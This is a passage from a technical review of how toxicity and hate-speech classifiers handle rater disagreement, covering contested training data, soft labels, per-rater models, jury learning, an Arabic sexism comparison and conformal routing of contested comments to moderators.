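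The model trained on tweets with three-to-two votes lost 7 points on a new topic, while the one trained on unanimous tweets lost less than 3. Perhaps much of what a model learns from contested tweets is specific to their topic, such as which political slogans tend to decide a close vote.

These overall scores could hide a gain on contested tweets, so the more important results are those for each level of the test set:

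| Training tweets | F1 on 5–0 | F1 on 4–1 | F1 on 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 (900) | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 (900) | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 (1,800) | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |

Replacing every unanimous tweet in the training set with a contested one, while keeping the set the same size, raised the score on contested tweets by 1.5 points and lowered the score on unanimous ones by 18.5. The 75/25 split between training and test tweets implies about 300 test tweets at each level of agreement, so each score is uncertain by nearly 6 points either way. The gain is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, while the loss is far too large to be explained by it.

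Leonardelli and colleagues' results do not rule out that contested training data work better for contested test data, although the paper concludes that they do. The best score on three-to-two tweets, 0.574, came from a training set twice as large as the contested one, and in the only comparison at equal size, the contested set came out slightly ahead. The results do suggest that any benefit is small. The paper does not report how the model trained on all three levels in equal parts did on three-to-two tweets alone, which is the score that would matter most to someone thinking of balancing their training data.

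Differences of a point or two in the overall scores deserve little weight. When classifiers were tested on a new topic, adding tweets with a three-to-two rater split to training data from the other two agreement levels lowered the average F1 from 0.732 to 0.722. But the change varied by topic, from a gain of 4 points on Black Lives Matter to a loss of 5 on the election.

### Are contested labels just noise?

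The majority labels on three-to-two tweets carry real information, since replacing them with coin flips cut F1 from 0.639 to 0.505. Leonardelli and colleagues repeated this test with the combined training sets, and the results suggest why contested tweets are worth so little:

| Training tweets | F1 without the 3–2 tweets | F1 with 3–2 tweets, majority labels | F1 with 3–2 tweets, random labels |
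|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.746 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| 4–1 | 0.734 | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.719 |

In every row, the majority labels give better results than random ones, but leaving the tweets out gives better results than either. This is what we would expect if some of the majority labels were wrong. A comment with a close vote gives the model a new example of difficult wording, but its label is not much better than a guess.

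That explanation would also limit what these results imply about balancing. Ten or fifteen votes per comment give a more reliable majority than five, so contested Detox comments may be more useful for training than contested tweets. Training on vote shares would avoid reducing a close vote to a yes or no. A larger training set would also help label errors average out, and Detox is far larger than the set of 900 tweets. But size alone doesn't solve the problem, because the gap that *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* found on HateXplain remained with more than 15,000 training posts.

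Detox is large enough for a proper test. A builder could train models on equally large sets with natural, balanced and filtered mixes, keep the class shares fixed, and score all the models on the same contested comments. If two models gave different answers on 30% of those comments, the builder would need about 2,900 contested comments to measure the difference in accuracy to within two percentage points. The builder should repeat each training run with several random starting points, since these can also change a score by a point or more.

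Leonardelli and colleagues recommend oversampling contested comments in future datasets, especially test sets. Their own experiments give little reason to do so in training, at least with majority labels from five raters. Whatever the mix, Balayn and Bozzon advise choosing the target distribution before collecting labels, and publishing both the target and the actual distribution.

### Dropping contested comments

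Some earlier research goes further and finds that removing contested items from training improves performance on contested test items. Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information?*, tried this on five language tasks, none of them toxicity. The closest was detecting bias in 1,041 sentences from American political blogs, each rated by five people. For every task, they measured agreement on each item, dropped the items below a cut-off from the training set, and left the test set alone. Scores are correlations for biased language and sadness, and F1 for the rest:

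| Task | All test items, unfiltered | All test items, filtered | Hard test items, unfiltered | Hard test items, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased language | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.144 | 0.210 |
| Word stemming | 0.797 | 0.796 | 0.568 | 0.569 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.330 | 0.361 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.370 | 0.382 |
| Sadness of headlines | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.115 | 0.265 |

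Filtering produced a statistically significant gain in four of the five tasks, either overall or on the hard items. Word stemming was the exception, and its agreement scores took too few values for fine filtering.

The largest gains are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The sadness dataset had 100 headlines, only 20 of them hard, and a correlation calculated from 20 items is very unstable. Where several cut-offs were possible, Jamison and Gurevych also chose the one that scored best on hard items in a development set, which favours filtering on that measure.

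With a stricter cut-off, the correlation for biased language fell from 0.236 to 0.140 overall and from 0.144 to 0.010 on hard items. Jamison and Gurevych attribute such losses to the shrinking training set. A builder who filters should therefore remove the most evenly split comments first and stop well before those with a single dissenter, which Leonardelli and colleagues found nearly as useful as unanimous ones.

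In Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's experiment on word relations, by contrast, adding hard items to the training set raised accuracy on hard test items by about a point. All these effects are modest, except for the losses from training on too little data or only on contested data. The older studies also used simple classifiers and small datasets, so the results could differ for a large language model. For a toxicity classifier, filtering also removes a large part of the toxic class. The classifier will still receive contested comments once it is in use, so the builder needs a plan for them.

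Another approach is a curriculum, which keeps the same mix of comments but presents easy examples first and harder ones later. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) applies this to language models that learn from a few labelled examples in their prompt, with no further training. It orders the examples from agreed to disputed, using the entropy of their votes, and compares this with random order. One of its three datasets consists of tweets about Brexit labelled for hate speech. A builder who already has disagreement scores could easily try a curriculum in ordinary training, because it needs no new labels and discards no comments.

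### Finding contested comments to label

Even if contested comments add little to training, a builder needs them for testing, and finding them by random sampling takes a lot of labelling. In the projection for Leonardelli and colleagues' tweets, 12.4% have a three-to-two vote, so a builder would have to label about 8,100 tweets to collect 1,000 of these.

They screened their own tweets with five classifiers, which is a shortcut. All five were BERT models trained on the same general collection of abusive tweets, with small differences. One was trained on every tweet twice, another on the offensive tweets twice, a third on the inoffensive tweets twice, and a fourth on fewer tweets. An older type of neural network correlated with the raters' votes about as well, at 0.50 compared with 0.51 for the BERT models.

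The figure of 0.51 is easy to misread as a measure of how well the classifiers predict disagreement. Leonardelli and colleagues published the full counts, and these reproduce the 0.51 if each tweet is placed on a six-step scale from unanimously inoffensive to unanimously offensive. It therefore mostly reflects agreement about how offensive a tweet is. If only the size of the split counts, whichever way it went, the same counts give a correlation of just 0.16. The share of tweets on which the raters split three to two shows what the screening does:

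| Classifiers' vote | Tweets labelled | Raters split 3–2 |
|---|---|---|
| Not offensive, 5–0 | 1,925 | 8% |
| Not offensive, 4–1 | 1,680 | 27% |
| Not offensive, 3–2 | 1,689 | 33% |
| Offensive, 3–2 | 1,682 | 35% |
| Offensive, 4–1 | 1,680 | 36% |
| Offensive, 5–0 | 2,097 | 33% |

Raters split as often over tweets that all five classifiers flagged as over tweets that divided the classifiers. Skipping the tweets that no classifier flagged makes contested tweets easier to find. Raters split three to two on about a third of the rest, so finding 1,000 contested tweets would require labelling about 3,000 tweets instead of 8,100. One classifier with a low threshold might well be enough for this filtering.

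Despite the saving, a test set built only from flagged tweets would leave out many contested ones. Tweets that no classifier flags make up most of the collection, and combining the table with the projected totals suggests that they contain slightly more than half of all the contested tweets. These are likely to include the sarcasm and veiled insults that classifiers miss. A builder should therefore also label a random sample of unflagged comments, and record each comment's chance of selection so that weights can restore the natural mix later.

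Active learning repeats this kind of selection during training. The model trains on the labels collected so far, picks the unlabelled comments whose labels would help it most, and trains again once raters have labelled them. The usual rule is to pick the comments whose predicted probability of being toxic is closest to 50%. This rule has a weakness for toxicity, because a prediction near 50% can mean either that the model hasn't learned the relevant wording or that people disagree about the comment. More labels help in the first case but not much in the second. For example, ten raters split evenly over the Detox comment "Shush sweetie, the adults are talking." Balayn and Bozzon attribute the split to missing information about who was talking to whom, and a model would gain little from a single yes-or-no label for the comment.

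When several raters label each comment, the builder also has to decide how many votes to buy and from whom. Balayn's thesis proposes, but does not test, choosing comment-rater pairs and aiming for a balanced mix during collection, so that nobody pays for votes that resampling would later discard.

A simpler scheme is to collect votes in two rounds. Every comment gets five votes, and only those with at least one dissenter get ten more. If 300 of 1,000 comments go on to the second round, this takes 8,000 votes instead of the 15,000 needed to give every comment fifteen. It will miss some contested comments, since five raters will all agree 17% of the time about a comment that 30% of people call toxic. The builder should assign disagreement levels from the ten later votes alone, because comments reach the second round only if the first five votes include a dissent, and counting those votes would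 make the comments look more contested than they are.

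## Training on vote shares or individual raters

The remedies in the last section change which comments a model trains on. A builder can instead keep every comment and change the target, the value the model learns to predict, from the majority label to the vote share or each rater's own vote. Either target is easy to try on a dataset that already has the individual votes.

### Vote shares as the target

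Soft-label training puts the vote share a into the loss where the majority label used to be:

ℓ = −a ln p − (1 − a) ln(1 − p),

where p is the model's probability of "toxic". For a comment that six of ten raters called toxic, a is 0.6, and the two kinds of label give these losses:

| Prediction p | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
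| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The soft-label loss is lowest when the classifier predicts 0.6, but it isn't zero even then, so the losses from the two kinds of training aren't comparable.

The soft-label loss also equals the average of ten ordinary losses, six with the label "toxic" and four with "not toxic". A builder whose software accepts only yes-or-no labels can therefore list each comment once per vote, with that vote as its label. The result is the same, except that comments with more votes count for more.

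Vote shares also avoid the distortion of taking the majority of a small panel, so a well-calibrated model trained on them estimates the proportion of people who would object to a comment. If a website wants a moderator to see every comment that at least 30% of people would object to, it can set the model's threshold at 0.3.

*Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that researchers were adjusting training for disagreement by 2012. The early methods penalized errors on unanimous examples more than errors on contested ones. Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict the distribution of votes as well as the main label, which improved results even on part-of-speech tagging. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) cites such results as a reason to publish every rater's labels.

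Soft labels seem to help most on tasks with a right answer. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) built soft labels from raters' disagreement, stated confidence and second choices, for tasks they describe as objective. Their classifiers improved in both performance and calibration, even when scored against hard labels. In such tasks, a split vote can mean the majority label is wrong. On HateXplain, where the answer is more a matter of opinion, *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports almost the same accuracy on disputed posts with soft labels (57.7%) as with majority labels (57.9%).

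### One output per rater

A vote share records how many raters objected, but not which ones. Davani and colleagues kept that information by giving each rater a separate output. BERT turns a comment into a list of 768 numbers, h, which all raters share. Each rater j then has a small output layer, called a head, that predicts the rater's vote:

pⱼ = σ(wⱼ · h + bⱼ),

where wⱼ and bⱼ are the rater's own weights and σ converts the score into a probability. The loss for a comment is the sum over the raters who labelled it. Every comment therefore improves the shared part of the model, while a rater's head learns only from that rater's votes. For a new comment, the model predicts a vote for everyone in the pool and takes the majority.

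The researchers tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labelled them for hate speech, about three per post, so each rater had labelled some 4,800 posts on average. The scores are for predicting the majority label:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 49.5% | 68.8% | 57.3% | 21 minutes |
| A separate model for each rater | 64.0% | 46.1% | 53.5% | 158 minutes |
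| Shared model, one head per rater | 59.0% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 22 minutes |

The shared model with separate heads gained two points of F1 and took almost no extra time. But part of that gain may come from the threshold. The majority-label model flagged about 39% more posts than the raters' majority did, while the shared model flagged about as many as the majority. A higher threshold for the majority-label model might have narrowed the gap in F1.

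Results on emotions in Reddit posts were less clear. With 82 raters, the per-rater model beat the majority-label model on only two of six emotions. When the researchers removed the 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 labels each, the per-rater model did better on four, although the ranges of scores still overlapped. On both datasets, the spread of the predicted votes generally tracked disagreement among raters better than a majority-label model's confidence did.

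*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* used a separate head for each of the 106 HateXplain raters with at least 50 training posts. The separate heads raised accuracy on agreed posts from 80.1% to 82.6% but lowered it on disputed posts from 57.9% to 54.5%. On disputed posts with the majority label "offensive", accuracy fell from 45% to 25%. The model averaged the probabilities from all its heads, and the paper notes that this can hide minority views that individual heads have learned. Fifty posts may also be too few to learn where one person draws the line between offensive and hateful.

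### When there are thousands of raters

Crowdsourced datasets usually have many raters who each label a few comments. Each head described above has 769 weights, so the heads for the Gab data have about 14,000 weights in total, trained on 87,000 votes. The Detox aggression set has 4,053 raters, so one head per rater would require 3.1 million weights, more than twice the number of votes. The shortage of votes per head is probably a bigger obstacle than the amount of computing needed, which is the concern Davani and colleagues raise.

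Kanclerz, Gruza and colleagues (2022) count an average of 337 votes per Detox rater in *What if Ground Truth is Subjective?*. If the average rater chose "aggressive" at the overall rate, only about 60 of those votes would be for "aggressive". Many raters cast far fewer votes in total. The roughly 1,600 raters whom an earlier Detox study dropped, mostly for having cast few votes, averaged about 94 each.

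Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification*, trained a language model to imitate ten Civil Comments raters, using between 50 and 400 examples. They concluded that a rater's perspective is hard to learn from fewer than about 100 examples. They also compared this training with showing the model a few examples in its prompt. With more data, the advantage of training grew when they tested on the same ten raters but shrank when they tested on ten new ones. The test with new raters used only 50 comments, but its result is consistent with the worry that a model can learn the habits of particular people without learning anything about everyone else.

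A rater embedding spreads the votes less thinly. It is a short list of numbers that represents one rater's tastes, and the model learns it during training along with everything else. Kanclerz and colleagues used 50 numbers per rater, about 200,000 in all for Detox, and multiplied them with the numbers that represent the comment. They also tried a simpler version, which receives only a measure of how far the rater's votes depart from the average, and a more flexible one, which adds a marker with the rater's identity to the start of the comment. They scored each model against individual votes on new comments by the same raters:

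| Model | F1 for "aggressive" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 52.7% | 72.6% |
| Comment and rater's departure from the average | 60.5% | 76.8% |
| Comment and rater embedding | 65.5% | 79.5% |
| Comment with identity marker | 70.0% | 81.9% |

The first model trained on every individual vote, so it is effectively a soft-label model. Adding the embedding raised its F1 by 13 points, and the simple measure of departure from the average alone raised it by eight. Much of what a model can learn about a Detox rater is therefore how strict that person is. The identity marker in the last row isn't a fair comparison, because only that version retrained the underlying language model. On a second dataset, of unhealthy conversations, the marker raised macro-F1 by around 20 points or more on every label, while the simple measure added almost nothing. Retraining may explain a good part of that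 difference.

An embedding or identity marker doesn't help predict the judgments of people who weren't in the training data, and a website's readers usually weren't. A builder who wants one decision for all readers still has to combine the predictions.

Another solution is to treat groups of like-minded raters as single raters. Davani and colleagues suggested this, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) implements it by clustering raters according to how often they agree. Its cluster models outperformed both majority-label and individual-rater models on several subjective tasks, and needed less training than one model per rater. However, a rater with unusual views may be outvoted within a cluster.

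Which of these methods can be used often depends on the dataset. A dataset with only majority labels, such as the Kaggle copy of Detox, cannot be used for any of them, and one with only vote shares can be used only for training on soft labels.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Once a model can predict individual votes, somebody has to decide how to combine them. Taking the majority of all raters favours whatever groups happen to be common among crowd workers. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave the choice to the person who runs the classifier. It works in four steps:

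1. The user describes a jury, for example twelve people, half of them women, with equal numbers from four ethnic groups.
2. The program fills the seats with randomly chosen raters from the dataset who fit the description.
3. It predicts how each of them would rate the comment, and averages the ratings.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and takes the median of their averages.

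The repeated draws also show how many juries of that kind would have decided differently. The program can search for the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a decision. Users can also match the jury to the comment, for example by having religious people judge comments about religion.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for a toxicity classifier. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found among the dataset's raters. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The jury model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a conventional model. For the combined rating, its error was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the conventional model.

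The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but whether the new decisions are better depends on whom the site wants to serve. Jury learning also requires data on who the raters are, and enough raters in each group. In the Detox data that Balayn and Bozzon used, only 30 raters were over 60, so every jury with seats for older people would draw on the same few raters.

### A direct comparison on Arabic comments

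Bazaid and Zubiaga provide the clearest recent test of the three targets. Their dataset, MuDAS, has 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and the raters disagreed on 34.1% of the comments about whether they were sexist. The same three native speakers labelled every comment in a dialect, so a per-rater model could learn from about 1,500 training comments for each rater, far more than Detox has.

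Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic relatives of BERT, called MARBERT and AraBERT, on majority labels, vote shares and individual votes. They call these models encoders. They also prompted GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and four smaller language models built for Arabic. They scored the decisions with macro-F1, and the match to the raters with a distance, 2|s − ŝ|, where s is the real vote share and ŝ the predicted one. These are the results on the combined test set of 1,347 comments:

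| Model | Target or question | Macro-F1 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders (mean of two) | Majority label | 0.765 | 0.496 |
| Encoders (mean of two) | Vote share | 0.774 | 0.462 |
| Encoders (mean of two) | Individual votes | 0.774 | 0.447 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Is it sexist? | 0.799 | 0.467 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | How many of three raters would say yes? | 0.809 | 0.398 |

The four Arabic language models did worse, all scoring below the 0.702 of a simple classifier based on word counts. Some had trouble with the question about three raters, and one of them, Fanar, gave a number above three for 958 of the 1,347 comments.

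Changing the target hardly affected the encoders' decisions. Bazaid and Zubiaga made 16 comparisons with majority-label training across the single-dialect and combined test sets, and the confidence interval for the change in macro-F1 included zero in every one. The distance improved more, but a simpler method, averaging the predictions of several majority-label models, might achieve much of the same improvement, because averaging makes predictions less extreme, much as soft labels do. When Bazaid and Zubiaga averaged the predictions from each encoder's three training runs before measuring the distance, the mean advantage of vote shares on the combined test set shrank from 0.034 to 0.009, and that of individual votes from 0.049 to 0.018.

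The overall distance also hides opposite changes on contested and unanimous comments. The next table shows how far each method moved the averaged predictions from those of majority-label training, with negative numbers meaning a closer match to the raters:

| Encoder and target | Contested | Unanimous | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARBERT, vote share | −0.258 | +0.104 | −0.007 |
| AraBERT, vote share | −0.214 | +0.078 | −0.011 |
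| MARBERT, individual votes | −0.086 | +0.004 | −0.024 |
| AraBERT, individual votes | −0.023 | −0.006 | −0.012 |

Training on soft labels made the encoders match the raters much more closely on contested comments, but less closely on unanimous ones. The pattern was similar within single dialects, except that it reversed for MARBERT on Egyptian comments. Training on individual votes had a smaller effect, and on the Saudi and Egyptian test sets it made the match on contested comments worse.

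If a model can't distinguish contested comments from unanimous ones, soft-label training makes its predictions less extreme for both. Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 comments. All three raters called 70 of them sexist, and two of the three called the other 30 sexist. Training on majority labels would pull the prediction for all 100 toward 1, while soft-label training pulls it toward the average vote share, 0.9. The soft-label prediction is closer to the contested comments' share of 0.67 but further from the unanimous comments' share of 1.

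In this example the average distance rises from 0.20 to 0.28, although 0.9 is exactly what the classifier was trained to predict. The average absolute difference is smallest when the classifier predicts the median vote share of a group. The average squared difference is smallest when it predicts the mean, and the soft-label prediction would score better on that measure. A builder's choice of measure can therefore determine whether soft labels look worthwhile.

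The share of contested comments in the test set can also change the overall result. With MARBERT's changes in the table, the gain on contested comments outweighs the loss on the rest only if more than about 29% of comments are contested. On a dataset with few contested comments, the overall match could get worse, although a model trained on fewer split votes would also make fewer intermediate predictions.

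None of the models reliably found the contested comments. On the combined test set, marking every comment as contested gives an F1 of 0.47. The two soft-label encoders scored 0.49 and 0.46, the per-rater encoders 0.42 and 0.36, and GPT-5.6 Terra 0.40. The best encoder ranked a random contested comment above a random unanimous one 65% of the time, compared with 60% for the word-count classifier, which was not trained on vote shares.

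### Opposite errors with similar scores

GPT-5.6 Terra and the majority-label encoders had fairly similar macro-F1 scores, but they failed on different comments. GPT-5.6 Terra labeled comments sexist 1.14 to 1.49 times as often as the raters' majority did, depending on the test set and the prompt, and 71% to 86% of its errors were false positives. The encoders flagged about as many comments as the majority did, but missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three raters labeled sexist, compared with 3% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

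Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 of the errors by hand. Of 89 false alarms that only GPT-5.6 Terra raised, 35 were religious or modesty advice, such as a comment telling a woman that the hijab is a duty and not a choice. All three raters had found 23 of those 35 acceptable. Another 22 were neutral debate about gender roles, money or law. Of 73 sexist comments that only the encoders missed, 21 contained a generalisation about women inside a longer text, and 20 prescribed roles for women without insulting them. One person did the sorting. It covered only errors, so the counts don't give the error rate for each kind of comment.

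The encoders had learned from local raters that religious advice is usually acceptable, but may have relied on openly insulting words to recognise sexism. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised subtler sexism but applied a different standard for what counts as sexist. On the Moroccan comments, it agreed 83% to 85% of the time with the two raters who called more than half of the comments sexist, and 73% of the time with the third, who called 35% sexist. It had the same definition of sexism as the raters, so the wording of the definition doesn't fully explain the difference. A builder who replaces a trained classifier with a prompted one may therefore be replacing the raters' standard with a stricter one, and macro-F1 will barely change.

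### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has compared methods on shared datasets. The first included only one subjective task, humour detection. The second, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), used only subjective tasks, including hate speech and offensive language, on the grounds that combined labels are "obviously inappropriate" for them. Its main score measured how closely predictions matched the distribution of rater votes, which put models that predict each rater's label at a disadvantage. In *iLab at SemEval-2023 Task 11 Le-Wi-Di* (2023), a team trained a model with one output per rater. The model wasn't directly optimising the match to the vote distribution, so the team stopped training by hand when that match was best.

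The third competition scored predictions of vote distributions and individual votes separately, and 15 teams attempted one or both (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence implies another, so the results apply to toxicity only by analogy. The three best systems all predicted individual votes first and added them up to get the distribution. This is some evidence that modelling raters helps even a builder who only wants the vote share, although the best systems differed from the others in many other ways.

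The winner, Opt-ICL, was a large language model further trained on each dataset. Its prompt contained as many of a rater's earlier labels as would fit. Its developers found that including these labels improved results a lot, while adding the rater's age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, benefited from including nationality and ethnicity. A developer who has a rater's past labels probably needs the demographic details less.

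Predicting individual votes was hard on the irony data, where 506 raters had cast about 186 votes each. A baseline that always gave the most common answer was wrong 31.6% of the time, and only the winning system, which was wrong 28.9% of the time, did significantly better. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters made the task hard, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data had 872 raters with only about 37 votes each, and four systems beat the baseline there. The sarcasm ratings ran from 1 to 6, and one rating on a scale may reveal more about a person's habits than a yes or no. All the raters in the test data had also appeared in training, so the competition didn't test predictions for new people.

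### Does a closer match mean better detection?

A model can match the vote shares more closely without making better decisions, because its predictions can change without crossing the decision threshold. Even a perfect predictor of vote shares would make the same yes-or-no decisions as a perfect predictor of majorities. Soft labels can improve decisions only indirectly, for example by reducing the influence of unreliable majority labels during training. That may be why they helped in Wu and colleagues' objective tasks but left accuracy on HateXplain and macro-F1 on MuDAS about the same.

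The best system for predicting yes-or-no labels may not be the best for predicting vote shares. In a 2023 competition on sexism in English and Spanish tweets, which Bazaid and Zubiaga describe, the team that ranked first with yes-or-no answers came 14th to 16th when the organisers scored predicted vote shares. Whether to train on soft labels therefore depends on how the site will use the output. If it only hides or shows comments at a threshold of 0.5, these results give little reason to expect an improvement from soft labels. Soft labels are more useful to a site that needs the proportion of people who would object, perhaps to set different thresholds for different forums.

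### What if the dissenting votes are mistakes?

All these methods assume that a minority vote expresses an opinion. Some minority votes are mistakes, and a soft label then trains the model to be less confident about a clear case. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* looked for signs of such mistakes in HateXplain, whose raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. It examined posts that raters disagreed about only in whether they were hateful or offensive. In 58% of the pairs of raters who chose different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who chose the same label.

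These raters apparently noticed the same words but applied different thresholds. The test doesn't cover posts that some raters found harmless, which matter most for toxicity. The paper also acknowledges that with three raters per post, one person's misreading can look exactly like a real difference of opinion.

Raters in MuDAS judged 96 comments a second time and repeated their first answer 93.4% of the time on average. Applying the formula from *The Disagreement Deconvolution* to that rate gives a rough estimate that 3.4% of votes were slips. If slips are equally common on all comments, about 10% of the comments on which three raters really agree will still show a split. These splits would make up roughly a fifth of the contested comments in MuDAS, and the rest would reflect real disagreement.

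Random slips at this rate change soft labels only slightly. A comment that everyone finds toxic gets 0.97 on average instead of 1, and one that 60% find toxic gets 0.59 instead of 0.60. A majority label for the second comment would be 0 or 1, both much further from 0.60.

Raters who answer "not toxic" to everything are a bigger problem, because they lower the soft labels of plainly toxic comments while the majority labels stay correct. A builder should remove these raters before computing vote shares. With a per-rater model, the builder can also remove them after training, since a careless rater's head learns to predict "not toxic" every time and can be left out of the final vote. Davani and colleagues warn against choosing heads by how well they match the majority, because that would suppress sincere minority views even more than majority voting does.

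## Predicting disagreement and sending contested comments to people

All the remedies so far leave every decision to the classifier. A website can instead use the classifier for the clear comments and send the contested ones to a moderator. To do that, the site has to estimate from a comment's text how contested it is, before anyone has voted on it.

### A classifier with two outputs

Villate-Castillo and colleagues built a system of this kind. They trained it on about 316,000 Civil Comments with at least ten raters each and tested it on about 39,000 others. It handles a comment in four steps:

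1. DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, turns the comment into a list of numbers.
2. One output layer uses the list to estimate the probability that the majority label is "toxic". Another uses it to estimate the disagreement score, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split.
3. Conformal prediction, a way of attaching a margin of error to any model's output, converts the probability into a set of plausible labels and the disagreement score into a range.
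4. The comment goes to a moderator if both labels are still plausible, or if the top of the range passes a threshold that the moderators chose. Otherwise the classifier's label stands.

The toxicity output trains with focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss on a comment by (1 − r)ᵏ, where r is the model's probability for the correct label and k is usually 2. If r is 0.95 for a clear comment and 0.6 for a contested one, the contested comment's ordinary loss is about 10 times as large, but its focal loss with k = 2 is more than 600 times as large. Focal loss therefore shifts training towards hard comments without using any data on disagreement.

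For the disagreement output, the researchers tried squared error, cross-entropy, and a version that divides the scale into 20 intervals and predicts which one the score falls in. They also grouped comments by disagreement score into bins 0.1 wide and weighted the loss by bin to make up for the uneven spread of scores. This is the same reweighting described in the earlier section on training mixes, but applied only to the disagreement task.

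Conformal prediction needs a set of labelled comments that the model didn't train on. For each one, the program computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. It then finds the cut-off c that is above 90% of these values. For a new comment, it keeps every label with a probability of at least 1 − c. For the disagreement score, it finds the margin that covers 90% of the model's errors on the same set of comments, then adds and subtracts that margin from each new prediction to get a range. In these experiments the ranges were about 0.63 wide on average, so the margin was about 0.32.

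This example uses the Detox comment about admin rights in cornflake packets, with invented model outputs. If c is 0.65, a label is kept only if its probability is at least 0.35. The model gives "toxic" 0.30 and "not toxic" 0.70, so only "not toxic" is kept, and on this test alone the comment would stay up without review. But the predicted disagreement score is 0.55, with a range from 0.23 to 0.87. If the moderators want to see comments whose score may reach 0.8, meaning four dissenters in ten, this comment is sent to them.

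A margin of 0.32 is very wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Because it is the same for every comment, it also can't change which comments look most contested. The top of the range passes 0.8 whenever the prediction itself passes 0.48, so a builder could get the same decisions by setting a lower threshold on the raw prediction. (The researchers also tried margins that vary from comment to comment.)

### How much the second output helps

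The table compares a classifier trained only on toxicity with the three versions that also predict disagreement. The last column covers comments for which both labels stayed plausible, and gives the share on which the classifier's own answer was wrong:

| Model | F1 | Wrong on flagged comments |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | 71.61 | 40.8% |
| With disagreement, cross-entropy | 72.15 | 40.8% |
| With disagreement, squared error | 72.48 | 41.1% |
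| With disagreement, 20 intervals | 71.89 | 42.0% |

The gains are tiny. The best F1 is 0.87 points higher, and in the best case a moderator who reviews 1,000 flagged comments finds 420 errors instead of 408. These two gains come from different versions. Villate-Castillo and colleagues give no range over repeated training runs, and a new random starting point can move a score by about as much. All three versions did improve on both measures, which is some evidence that the gains are real. The last column also has little room for improvement, since a model that was wrong on much more than half of the flagged comments could be made more accurate by reversing its answers on them.

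Two of the three versions improved the logarithmic loss but worsened expected calibration error, another common measure of calibration, while the third did the opposite.

Predicting disagreement is more useful for finding contested comments. The toxicity-only classifier can flag a comment only when its prediction is uncertain. This caught at most about 45% of the comments that counted as ambiguous, and flagged about 28% of the others. With a disagreement output, the researchers set the threshold to catch 85% of the ambiguous comments, and the system then flagged about 56% of the others. Random flagging that caught 85% of the ambiguous comments would also flag 85% of the others, so the predictions are better than chance. But separate models for toxicity and disagreement did almost as well as the combined one (56.4% against 56.2% with squared error and a fixed margin). The main advantage of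 combining them is that a site runs only one model.

The paper's combined score, "Review F1", is less informative than it looks because it averages the share of errors among flagged comments with the recall of ambiguous ones, and the researchers fixed that recall in advance. The 20-interval version scores higher partly because they set its recall at 95%. At that recall, one variant flagged only 43% of unambiguous comments, but its ranges contained the true disagreement score 79% of the time instead of the intended 90%. Its flags also correlated less with actual disagreement (0.20) than those from squared error with a fixed margin (0.46).

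These results don't test the claim about Wikipedia Detox, because no model in the study was trained on it. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test the system on an ordinary mix of comments, where the workload could be heavy. If 12% of a site's comments were contested, as in the Twitter projection by Leonardelli and colleagues, and the error rates stayed the same, the system would send about 60% of all comments to moderators, and only 17% of those would be contested. The share sent would probably be lower in practice, since an ordinary mix contains many harmless comments that are easy to recognise, but a builder should measure it before promising anything to moderators.

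### What 90% coverage can hide

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage, which means that over all comments, the set of plausible labels contains the majority label at least 90% of the time. A set with both labels always contains the majority label, so in practice the guarantee limits how often the system acts alone on a wrong label. The guarantee holds for any model, but only if new comments resemble the ones used for calibration, so it doesn't cover a builder who calibrates on Wikipedia comments and then moderates a news site.

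The 90% is also an average. Suppose four fifths of comments are clear and the set contains the right label for 95% of them, while for the contested fifth it does so only 70% of the time. Overall coverage is then

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%,

exactly as promised. Of every 100 comments, the system gets 4 clear ones and 6 contested ones wrong without telling anyone. The contested fifth supplies most of the unnoticed errors, although the purpose of the system was to send such comments to people. Villate-Castillo and colleagues report coverage of about 90% for toxicity, but only for the test set as a whole.

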